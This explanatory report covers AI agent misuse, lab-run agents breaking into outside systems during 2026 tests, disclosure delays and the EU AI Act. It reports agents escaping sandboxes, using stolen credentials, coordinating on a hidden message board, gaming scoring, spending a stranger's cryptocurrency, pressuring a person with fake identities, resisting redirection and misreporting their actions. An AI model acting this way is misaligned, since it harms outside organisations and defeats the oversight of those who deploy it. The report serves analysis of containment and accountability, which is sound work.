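Suspension is also harder when a vendor sits between the lab and the user. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* mentions extortionists who used Cursor, the coding agent from the PocketOS case, to break into seven organisations. A lab that supplies a model to such a tool may see only the vendor's account. Suspending that account would block all the vendor's legitimate customers as well as the extortionists. The lab would do better to ask the vendor to find and remove the extortionists.

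Finally, a lab can tell customers about known weaknesses. It knows which accounts use an affected model but often not which of them have connected it to email or payments, so it has to warn everyone in general terms and leave each customer to work out whether the warning applies. The wording can also affect what customers check. Google titled its notice about a flaw in Gemini CLI, its coding agent, "Update to the Trust Model". Meged approves of this title because it presents the problem as structural. It would give customers a reason to check what else their agents trust, while a notice about one repaired bug might not.

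### How the type of supply changes the lab's reach

The lab has the most control over an agent it hosts itself and almost none over an open-weight model after release.

| How the customer gets the model | What the lab sees | What the lab can change or stop |
|---|---|---|
| A finished agent that the lab hosts | Requests, tool calls and many of the agent's settings | The model, the harness and the user's account |
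| A model reached through the lab's interface | Whatever text and tool results the customer's software sends | The model and the customer's access to it |
| A model that a cloud company hosts | Whatever the cloud company agrees to pass on | New versions of the model; suspension usually depends on the cloud company |
| An open-weight model that others run | Nothing | Future releases only |

Hosting also affects who can repair a flaw. AWS fixed its hosted agent service for every customer at once, with no action needed from them. But The Hacker News found that a comparable weakness was still present on 5 August in Strands, open-source code that the researchers say the service builds on. Not every program that uses Strands is exposed, but whoever runs one has to check whether it is and, if so, protect it. AWS acted here as a platform provider, but a lab that hosts its own agent can also fix it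 for all customers at once.

An open-weight model keeps the lab's training when it is released, but anyone who has the weights can train it further and weaken its refusals. The lab can publish a safer version, but it can't recall the old one or find out who has it.

Another company may still have some control. In August 2026, Cloudflare's *DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro now available on Workers AI* announced that paying customers could run two models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek on Cloudflare's hosting service and build agents with them. Cloudflare, not DeepSeek, can close a customer's account there. If someone runs the same model on their own hardware, there is no account to close.

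### The espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in 2025

These differences matter most when the customer is the attacker. An honest retailer limits its agent's permissions and monitors it, but an attacker has no reason to restrict an agent to protect the victim. The lab may then be the only party besides the victims that can intervene.

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation that was using Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its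 detection software and began work on spotting such attacks earlier.

Anthropic was the main point of control because it supplied both the model and the agent and could close the accounts. It could also see activity against many targets, while each victim could see only the attack on itself. Monitoring limited the campaign, but Anthropic detected it only after sustained activity and reported that some break-ins succeeded.

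Most of what is public about the case comes from Anthropic. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports scepticism about the company's claim that AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic also had to correct the peak speed in its announcement from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. These doubts concern how independently the agents worked, so they don't weaken the evidence that a lab can ban an attacker's accounts. A more important limit, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that it can see only how people use Claude, so it had no direct way of knowing whether the group carried on with another company's model.

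### The website break-ins of October 2026

A year later, an outside researcher discovered a larger campaign that no lab had publicly reported. *Inside Cairn* (Fagerland, 2026) describes control panels that attackers had left open on the web. The panels belonged to Cairn, an open-source program that coordinates AI agents. Cairn's author has said it was not meant for hacking.

According to Reuters, the most active attacker began on 25 September and within about three weeks had tried to break into more than 1,200 websites. The agents succeeded at over 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. Fagerland estimated that the AI use cost about $5,000, or $50 per successful break-in. Reuters describes the attacker as one hacker, but Fagerland's report links 14 panels and more than 1,100 projects to a single cluster of activity, which it also calls a group, so the attacker may have been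 more than one person.

The response came mainly from the researcher, journalists and victims, and Reuters doesn't report any action by a lab. Fagerland withheld the panels' addresses until someone could take the panels down, and TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* reports that he was working with Reuters to notify victims. Deere said it had taken remedial action and had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information.

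It's unclear which lab could have acted. Reuters reports that the attacker appeared to use a mixture of DeepSeek and Claude Code. According to TechRadar, Fagerland thought it was probably Claude Code running with a DeepSeek model, although this is very hard to determine. If he is right, Anthropic supplied the harness but may never have received the requests, so banning an account might have achieved little. The requests could have gone to DeepSeek, to another company hosting its model or to the attacker's own hardware. The $5,000 figure is an estimate, not a bill, so it doesn't show where they went.

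A victim can't find out which lab made an agent by asking it. Exame's *'Eu sou o Claude'* (2026) reports on agents that tried to get around the restrictions of a Chinese map service. Some told investigators that they were Claude, but their code didn't resemble Claude's. The investigators then asked other models who they were. With no instructions about its identity, Tencent's Hy3 claimed to be Claude in 29 of 36 tests, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 9 of 44. A website owner who believed such an answer could report the attack to the wrong lab.

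Attackers can also prepare for a suspension. Unit 42, a security research team, describes another Chinese-speaking attacker who ran DeepSeek through independent agent software and had also configured several other models. If one lab had cut this attacker off, the other models would still have been available.

A lab is therefore the main point of control when an attacker depends on a model the lab hosts and the lab can see enough to recognise the attack. Both conditions held for Anthropic in 2025, but there is no good evidence that they held for any single lab in October 2026.

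### Whether agent flaws are "out of scope"

Some security researchers complain that labs accept responsibility for the model but not for flaws in the rest of an agent. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* makes this complaint on behalf of a company whose researchers had reported flaws in several AI tools. Vendors "almost universally" told them that problems such as prompt injection and browser weaknesses were "out of scope". The article's author has an interest in the dispute, and the article doesn't name the vendors or describe any individual report, so readers can't check how fair the refusals were.

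OpenAI's written policy contradicts part of the complaint. In addition to its ordinary security bounty, OpenAI has a safety bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting problems. It accepts reports of prompt injection that reliably hijacks a victim's agent, even if the problem isn't a conventional security vulnerability. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* describes the safety bounty as covering design or implementation problems that lead to material harm.

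However, ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports that the behaviour must be reproducible at least 50 percent of the time. A threshold makes sense, because the same model can respond differently to the same text and staff need to confirm a report. But an attack that works one time in ten would not qualify, even though an attacker can keep trying until it succeeds.

Anthropic and Google also acted on Novee's reports, although the flaws were in their harnesses. Anthropic paid a bounty and issued a fix in each round, and Google published an advisory with the highest severity score. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性* (2026) reports that all three vendors had fixed the flaws before Novee published them. The complaint is therefore wrong as a general claim about labs, at least for products they supply themselves.

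Meged's criticism is narrower and harder to dismiss. He told Help Net Security that each of Anthropic's fixes closed the hole he had reported, but that he kept finding new ways to exploit the same weakness in the design. He argues that paying a bounty for each bug implies that the matter is closed when the underlying exposure remains. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of bad faith, and he thinks it was right to pay.

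Labs can reasonably reply that they can't fix everything researchers report. If the retailer gives its refund agent an account with no spending limit, changing the model won't add one. Anthropic's framework likewise lets users decide which routine tasks an agent may perform without asking again. This reply is much weaker when the flaw is in a default setting, because the lab chose the setting and the customer relied on it.

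### What strict safeguards cost defenders

A lab could respond to the misuse campaigns by making its models refuse more security work, but many people who request that work are defenders. An engineer checking her employer's website for weaknesses may send nearly the same request as a criminal checking someone else's. The lab sees the request but not the contract that authorises her test, so a model that refuses the criminal will sometimes refuse her too.

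Even an accurate filter can refuse many more defenders than attackers, because most requests are legitimate. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 of every 100,000 security requests are malicious, and that a filter blocks 95 percent of those and wrongly blocks 2 percent of the rest. It would block 95 malicious requests and 1,998 legitimate ones, or about 21 legitimate requests for each malicious one.

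Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the model refuses. Blocking help with a break-in could prevent serious harm, and the engineer can try again with proof of her authority. Refusing to explain a suspicious log file protects almost nobody and could delay her during an attack. Anthropic similarly defends releasing capable models by arguing that the abilities attackers misuse are also crucial for defence. Its own investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the espionage case. Anthropic profits from releasing these models, but its argument is sound, if incomplete.

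Strict refusals also lose some of their benefit when attackers can switch to an open-weight model. Defenders can switch too, and a company that keeps such a model on its own hardware can use it during an attack without a lab's permission. But someone has to set it up beforehand, and it may be less capable than the model that refused.

Vetting works better for organisations that can complete it in advance. A large security firm can prove its identity to several labs and have access before it needs it. The owner of a small website probably won't apply until someone has broken in, when waiting for approval would do the most harm.

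## When labs' own agents entered outside systems in 2026

A lab can see far more of what its own agents do in tests than of what its customers' agents do. It trained the model, set the task, built the network around the agent and keeps all the records, so it is the developer, operator and user at once. In 2026, agents that labs were training or testing still got into company and government systems, and some labs took months to find out.

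### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. It ran the test without the filters that block dangerous cyber requests in its public products, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. It relied instead on sandboxes with no direct internet access.

The agents could still reach an internal service that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, they exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service to get onto the internet. They found credentials there that some Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they used these credentials, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run code on 41 server processes and download four private code repositories. They also used an account on another company's storage service without permission and took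 over a customer's application on the cloud service Modal.

Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and it reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing whose agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

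On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. The next day its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its records contained the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI told Hugging Face that same day that its own agents were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July. The companies could quickly link the attack to OpenAI because Hugging Face had detected it and kept good records, which the owner of a small website might not have done.

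### The warnings OpenAI missed

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the package service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the service became a message board. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and reaching the internet when it should not have.

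On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the service as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the service, and investigators then found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and blocked the routes it knew about. It resumed cyber testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

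OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. No supplier was withholding anything from OpenAI, but the information still did not reach the people there who could have stopped the test. The July repairs addressed the flaw the agents had used but not their tendency to look for flaws.

After the attack, OpenAI disabled ExploitGym, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that had done most of the damage. It removed the package service from that research environment, put high-risk code in more strongly isolated sandboxes and added a separate layer of network controls. It also expanded its use of software that monitors what models write while reasoning. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if this software raises a severe alert and they cannot rule out a false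 alarm within 30 minutes.

The 30-minute rule is probably the most useful of these changes because it reverses the decision of 27 June. Staff now need a reason to let a test continue, rather than a reason to stop it. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but an attack that investigators have already studied is easier to detect than a new one.

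### What METR found

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. METR is a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Two of its staff and a researcher from another non-profit, Redwood Research, spent six days in total at OpenAI. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

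About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, because the software flaw they had to exploit could not be exploited. By OpenAI's count, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 percent), yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

OpenAI's report describes agents that were cheating by looking for solutions online, but METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers, but they believed the scoring software would also check how they had obtained them. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not built such a check. If METR is right, hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed the agents' main reason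 for attacking.

OpenAI set the dates METR's investigation could cover and could remove any non-public information from the published text, although METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was lost except where it notes otherwise. METR relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to read the transcripts. It did not examine OpenAI's response or repairs, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI alone. That account is fairly credible because it reflects badly on the company.

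### The Medicare portal and the Philadelphia police

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines bypassed restrictions on the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had not accessed personal information. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that the Australian authorities did not learn of the breach until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 24 September after speaking to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it, according to the Associated Press.

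The data was not very sensitive, but the delay mattered because the Australian authorities had no particular reason to check what else the agent had accessed, or to close the gap it had used, until OpenAI told them.

OpenAI found other incidents late too. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026), which draws on reporting by Fortune, describes four incidents from June that OpenAI made public in October. The company had discovered three of them only in August or September. In one, an agent assigned to find public information entered an organisation's internal system and downloaded 147,451 rows from non-public tables. It also changed the system, and it kept its access after the changes were reversed.

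On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, claiming that it might have information about a case. This involved no break-in. Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and one of those pages was on the police site. The message was marked as spam and never reached the police. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October, 83 days later, and said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

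Better training may help, but Anthropic could have prevented this more reliably by running the exercise on copies of web pages or by blocking the agent from submitting forms. Access controls on the police site could not have stopped the agent, because the form was open to everyone.

### When an outside tester ran the environment

Responsibility is harder to assign when a lab hires another company to test its model. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity exercises. Each model had received a fictional scenario and instructions to retrieve secret information from another machine on the network. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. It contacted the organisations but did not name them publicly.

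Spot checks would probably have missed these incidents. If each one occurred in a single run, checking a random 1 percent of the runs would have had only about a 3 percent chance of including any of them.

The Associated Press' reporting suggests that a tester was involved in these break-ins, although they look like the work of one lab. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company during a test by Irregular, a security start-up. A spokesperson for Irregular said the cause was the test-environment issue Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier.

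Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026) reports that Meta said a misconfiguration by the tester, Irregular, had accidentally given the model internet access, and that the model had not escaped from a sandbox. The model then exploited a flaw in another company's service and changed that company's internal systems. Meta did not name the company or explain what had changed.

Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May, also during tests that Irregular was running. It guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. Google confirmed this on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

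Irregular should be held responsible for the network settings, since it ran the environment. But the labs knew the models they handed over might be able to hack real companies, and they could have required proof that the environment was closed before the tests began. Trying to reach an outside website from inside the sandbox would have been a simple check. Meta's distinction between an escape and a misconfiguration helps establish which company made the mistake, but it makes no difference to the company whose systems the model changed. That company had no contract with Meta or Irregular for this test and no chance to refuse it.

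Sharing a tester also exposes several labs to the same faults. Tom's Guide reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic all traced their incidents to misconfigured environments. Each lab would have seen its own test results, but Irregular was best placed to notice a fault affecting several of its clients. If someone had spotted the Gemini break-ins in May, Irregular could have checked the other labs' tests straight away.

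In another case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 in the summer to break into a simulated computer network. When its first efforts failed, the model tried to get malware into a real code repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and created fake identities to pressure a person into approving it. The institute ran the test, so it was best placed to keep the model away from real people.

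In findings published on 23 October, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 was very hard to steer off the attack after starting it, despite being told that it was on the wrong path and was dealing with real developers. Anthropic said that its newer models are less likely to behave this way. The problem may not be limited to one lab, since CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) also reports unauthorised actions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during security evaluations.

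### How long outsiders waited

| Incident | When it happened | When the lab's role became known |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July to Hugging Face; 21 July to the public |
| OpenAI's agent on the Medicare portal | 18 June | September |
| OpenAI's agents on RubyGems | From 11 May | September, through outside researchers |
| Google's Gemini at three companies | May | 18 September to the public, after a journalist's inquiry |
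| Anthropic's false tip in Philadelphia | 18 July | 9 October to the public |

The Hugging Face attack was the most serious of these incidents and had the shortest wait before disclosure. The wait may have been shorter partly because OpenAI treated the attack as a security incident, for which it had an established procedure that included telling those affected. It treated its agents' takeover of the German-language wiki as misalignment, meaning that a model was not acting as its developers intended. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's explanation that it had historically handled misalignment "largely as a research question" and reported it in research publications.

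Fortune (2026) reports that agents made more than 15,000 edits to the wiki. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted directions to a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly after people or systems connected with OpenAI visited the site, which suggests that the company knew about it well before outside researchers published their findings in September. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI saw the activity as another example of misalignment it had already documented, but the moderators still had thousands of edits to clean up.

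OpenAI has since accepted that it needs standards for disclosing misalignment, and TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that it is working on a framework. A sensible framework would require disclosure when an agent enters or changes something that belongs to someone else. That would cover the wiki and the Medicare portal without requiring a notice every time an agent behaves oddly inside a lab.

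### How many incidents there were

The published totals range from 19 to tens of thousands because they count different things.

OpenAI's public incident page listed 19 incidents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. The company had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September and expected to notify more. According to TechSpot, OpenAI also sends a notice when it cannot tell whether the information was meant to be public, so a notice does not necessarily mean that an agent hacked the organisation or saw private data. The number of confirmed break-ins could therefore be much lower than the number of notices. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that California's November lawsuit against OpenAI refers to at least 80 incidents.

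*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on unnamed sources, gives the largest figure. Its sources said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The total includes both failed and successful attempts, and both tests and real-world events. In some of the tests, the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the incidents had caused no known harm.

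A total that large can result from a low rate of misbehaviour, because labs carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs. If 4 percent of 500,000 runs included a forbidden step, there would be 20,000 incidents. The rate also depends on the test. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 percent of runs in one experiment, which the company had designed so that escaping was the only way to complete the task. The figure of "tens of thousands" is evidence that models often try things their developers have forbidden, and that labs depend on containment to make most of those attempts harmless, but it should not be read as a number of victims.

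OpenAI's review covers about 50 petabytes of records, too many for people to read. AI systems select possible cases, and human investigators examine the evidence. The work uses about 7,000 specialised chips and costs more than $500,000 a day. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026) reports that the review could take months. OpenAI had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack by early October, but it cannot yet rule out that something remains in the records.

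In September, after another containment failure, the lab also paused training of its most capable models until it was confident that it had additional safeguards. On 28 September it announced that it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had safety concerns. According to Free Press Journal, tests had reportedly found that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to describe accurately what it had done. Such a model would be a particular problem for an enterprise that relies on an agent's own reports.

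Outside assessors will also get more access to OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire will examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. Their independence is limited, because Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons. Outside assessors watching in June might have questioned the decision to let the test continue, but only if OpenAI had given them access to that test.

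### Whether the agents went "rogue"

Press reports often describe these agents as "rogue". In TechRadar's *‘Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame’* (2026), Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable argues that the word presents engineering failures as acts of rebellion and gives companies a scapegoat. In his view, an agent that behaves unpredictably is almost always doing what its developers optimised it to do, by a shortcut they failed to foresee.

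Much of the evidence supports Montel, although Tenable sells security products and so benefits when companies see these incidents as security problems. OpenAI accidentally gave agents impossible tasks, connected them to a shared service and let the test continue after an alert. It also found that its training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made such behaviour more likely. In the Irregular tests, models were given a fictional target but had access to the real internet, and they may have mistaken real companies for part of the exercise.

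This explanation is less complete for agents that recognised they were acting outside their task and continued anyway. METR found such reasoning among the agents that attacked Hugging Face. In a separate incident on 26 June, an OpenAI model found somebody's cryptocurrency wallet and spent money from it to complete its task. In its written reasoning, the model considered whether it had permission, then argued that the wallet's details were public, the funds were probably abandoned and somebody else might steal them anyway. Another model repeatedly questioned whether its actions were ethical while bypassing a block on a government website to download 24 years of data on hospital beds.

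The poor containment made the attack possible, but not every agent in the test took part. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that some refused to target Hugging Face because they considered doing so unethical, and "walked away" from the group.

Reasoning written before an action is better evidence of why an agent acted than an explanation written afterwards, such as the PocketOS agent's, but it does not prove that the model understood right and wrong as a person would, or that it acted with malice. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

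The agents' own text contained the information that an action was out of scope, and they took the action anyway, so a clearer statement of the limits would not have been enough by itself. However, OpenAI found in early experiments that the instructions and harness from its public products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test. A hundredfold drop in the number of attackers would have left about seven of the 700. That might still have been too many, because a single agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials and posted them for all the others to use.

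OpenAI concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security, CyberScoop reports. That seems right, and it doesn't reduce the company's responsibility, because OpenAI both trained the models and built the sandbox. "Rogue" is a poor word for either failure because it suggests that nobody could have prevented it.

The distinction matters more when the tester and the lab are separate organisations. The tester is responsible for an environment that lets a model reach real companies, and the lab is responsible for a model that keeps attacking after it has been told to stop. Tighter containment at the UK institute could have protected the person on GitHub, but it would not have made Mythos 5 any easier to steer away from an attack.

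## What regulators require of each party, and what they can check

If an AI agent enters someone else's systems during a test, the owner can blame the lab, the tester or both, but a regulator can act only against a company that had a legal duty. The EU's AI Act, often described as the first comprehensive AI law, is the main attempt to set out such duties. It was proposed in 2021, before companies used AI agents widely, and entered into force in August 2024, with its duties taking effect in stages.

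### Three sets of duties

The AI Act gives separate duties to the lab that provides a general-purpose model, the company that builds an AI system on it and the enterprise that uses the system.

The lab has to document how it trained and tested the model, and give information to the firms that build on it. Reed and colleagues point out that this information is generic. A lab can describe known biases in its training data, but it probably can't predict how the risks will differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London.

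The Act places further duties on labs with the most capable models. If a model's abilities could cause serious harm across the EU market, the Act classes it as having "systemic risk", and the lab must test for that risk, reduce it and report serious incidents. Regulators presume that a lab complies with these duties if it follows a voluntary Code of Practice. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, the code requires labs to assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Labs must also test how a model behaves with tools attached, and restrict or withhold it if a risk is unacceptable.

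The company that builds an agent, which the Act calls the system provider, has heavy duties only if the agent is "high-risk". An agent is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if it is intended for use in one of eight listed areas, including education, employment and the justice system. The provider must then make the agent suitably accurate and robust, design it so that people can oversee and stop it, and register it in an EU database. In most cases the provider checks its own compliance, and no regulator has to approve the agent before it goes on sale.

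An enterprise that uses a high-risk agent must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the agent, check the quality of the data it supplies, monitor the agent, and keep its logs. Reed and colleagues describe most of these as duties to take care, so an enterprise can meet them even if the agent causes harm. The enterprise has a stricter duty to suspend the agent when it has reason to think the agent may be dangerous.

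The high-risk duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. According to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), compliance was more burdensome than expected because the technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late.

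The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national market surveillance authorities supervise most systems. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the AI Office alone supervises a system if the same company or group made both the system and its model.

| Party | Main duties | When they apply | Usual supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
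| Lab providing a general-purpose model | Documentation and information for builders; risk tests and incident reports for the most capable models | Already | AI Office |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Accuracy, robustness, means of oversight, registration, incident reports | From December 2027 or August 2028 | National authority, or the AI Office if the same company made the model |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Following instructions, competent oversight, monitoring, logs, suspension | From December 2027 or August 2028 | National authority |

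### An enterprise that builds or changes an agent

If the retailer's engineers build the refund agent on a lab's model, the retailer is a provider as well as a deployer, even if it never sells the agent. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) explains that a company also counts as a provider if it develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, and that putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's own use in the EU.

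Being a provider would make little difference to the retailer, because refunds for shoppers are not one of the eight areas. The retailer would have to support its staff in learning about AI, a duty that the Omnibus relaxed, but the Act wouldn't require it to cap refunds, log them or have a clerk approve them. The classification depends on what an agent is for, not what it can access, so an agent that only ranks job applicants is high-risk, while one with unlimited access to a payment account may not be. *Regulating AI Agents* makes a similar criticism, that an agent's risk depends on its tools, permissions and surroundings, which may have little to do with its stated purpose.

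If the retailer bought the refund agent from a vendor and later used it to score clerks' work and decide whom to dismiss, it would become the provider of a high-risk system, because that use falls within the employment area. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a firm also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk system or substantially modifies one that remains high-risk. Before using the agent on its clerks, the retailer would have to inform them and their representatives, under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*.

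The vendor would no longer be the provider of that system, but it would have to help the retailer comply. The Omnibus specifies that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. Reed and colleagues say this information often fails to reach the firm that needs it. However, if the vendor has clearly specified that its product is not to be changed into a high-risk system, it owes none of this help, and the retailer would still have all of a provider's duties.

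Under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system is high-risk from the start unless its provider excludes high-risk uses throughout the instructions, contracts and terms of service. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that a disclaimer is not enough if those materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. If the vendor's instructions showed managers how to compare staff but its terms banned the practice in one line, the vendor might be the provider of a high-risk system even before the retailer changed anything.

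The builder of a high-risk agent must also have a written agreement with whoever supplies its model, tools or other components, covering the information and technical access the builder needs. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A retailer that builds a high-risk agent on an open-source harness therefore has to work out the harness's weaknesses for itself. *Regulating AI Agents* says that companies supplying tools to agents are often neither model providers nor system providers, so the Act governs them mainly through these contracts.

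CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real supply chains are often more complex than the Act's fixed roles. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) treats companies that fine-tune a model as a separate party from those that first trained it. That seems better than leaving the original lab accountable for fine-tuning, as CoSAI's matrix does.

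### Whether the Act covers a lab's test that goes wrong

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes from the Act research, testing and development that takes place before a company puts a model or system on the market or into service. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions".

OpenAI's July test fits the exclusion until the agents got out, because the company was measuring what a research model could do in a sandbox, before any release of that model. The legal position is less clear once the agents reached Hugging Face. The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check the system against the Act's requirements. An accidental escape doesn't fit that definition well, because OpenAI did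 not plan to test anything on Hugging Face.

But if an escape still counts as laboratory testing, a lab with an insecure sandbox is better off than one that openly arranges a test on live systems and follows the rules for it. Lawmakers are very unlikely to have wanted that. It isn't clear whether a court would follow the exception's wording, which favours the lab, or its purpose, which favours the outsider.

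The exclusion is weaker for models that are already on sale. Claude Haiku 4.5 was available to customers when it sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police during a test, and Anthropic had deliberately set it to work on live web pages rather than in a simulation. The EU might still have no role, because the website was American and the Act covers systems that companies put on the EU market or whose output is used in the EU.

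Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, concludes that the Act applies to agents that a lab uses for its own work without releasing them, unless the lab developed and uses them solely for scientific research and development. Testing before internal use arguably falls outside the Act. The memorandum describes the whole question as open because the Act does not explicitly state that it covers internal models or systems.

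A regulator may not need to settle how Article 2(8) applies. Pistillo notes that a lab covered by the systemic-risk rules has to assess and reduce those risks throughout a model's life, including during development. The Code of Practice allows the lab to continue developing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. If agents break out of a sandbox and attack a company, that is strong evidence about two of the code's four risks, loss of control and cyberattacks. The AI Office could therefore ask whether the lab's risk assessment was still credible after the escape. This would not directly penalise the break-in, but other EU law might, because Article 2(8) requires tests to comply with it.

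### Where the Act fits agents badly

*Regulating AI Agents*, which first appeared in March 2026, argues that the Act covers agents in principle but suits products that change little after sale. Its accuracy requirement, for example, is easier to apply to an image classifier, which is either right or wrong about a picture, than to an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, where there may be no single correct way to do it.

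An agent can also be good at one part of a job and bad at another, and an average accuracy score would hide the difference. The paper describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and stocked drinks that employees wanted, but sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who asked.

A provider must design a high-risk agent so that people can monitor, override and stop it, and may specify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out. It is unclear whether the deployer must implement all of them, because its general duty to follow the provider's instructions may not extend to a complex oversight system. This gap matters because the deployer is closest to what the agent does. The rules also assume that an agent can stop in a safe state, but an agent that has just sent money to a stranger may have no safe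 state to return to.

Much of the Act depends on companies judging themselves. Providers classify their own systems, which is difficult even in good faith. In an expert-led study of 106 uses of AI, nearly 40 percent did not clearly belong in any risk category. A body whose members come largely from industry is writing the technical standards, which were due in the last quarter of 2026. The accuracy standard describes how to measure accuracy but sets no minimum for agents.

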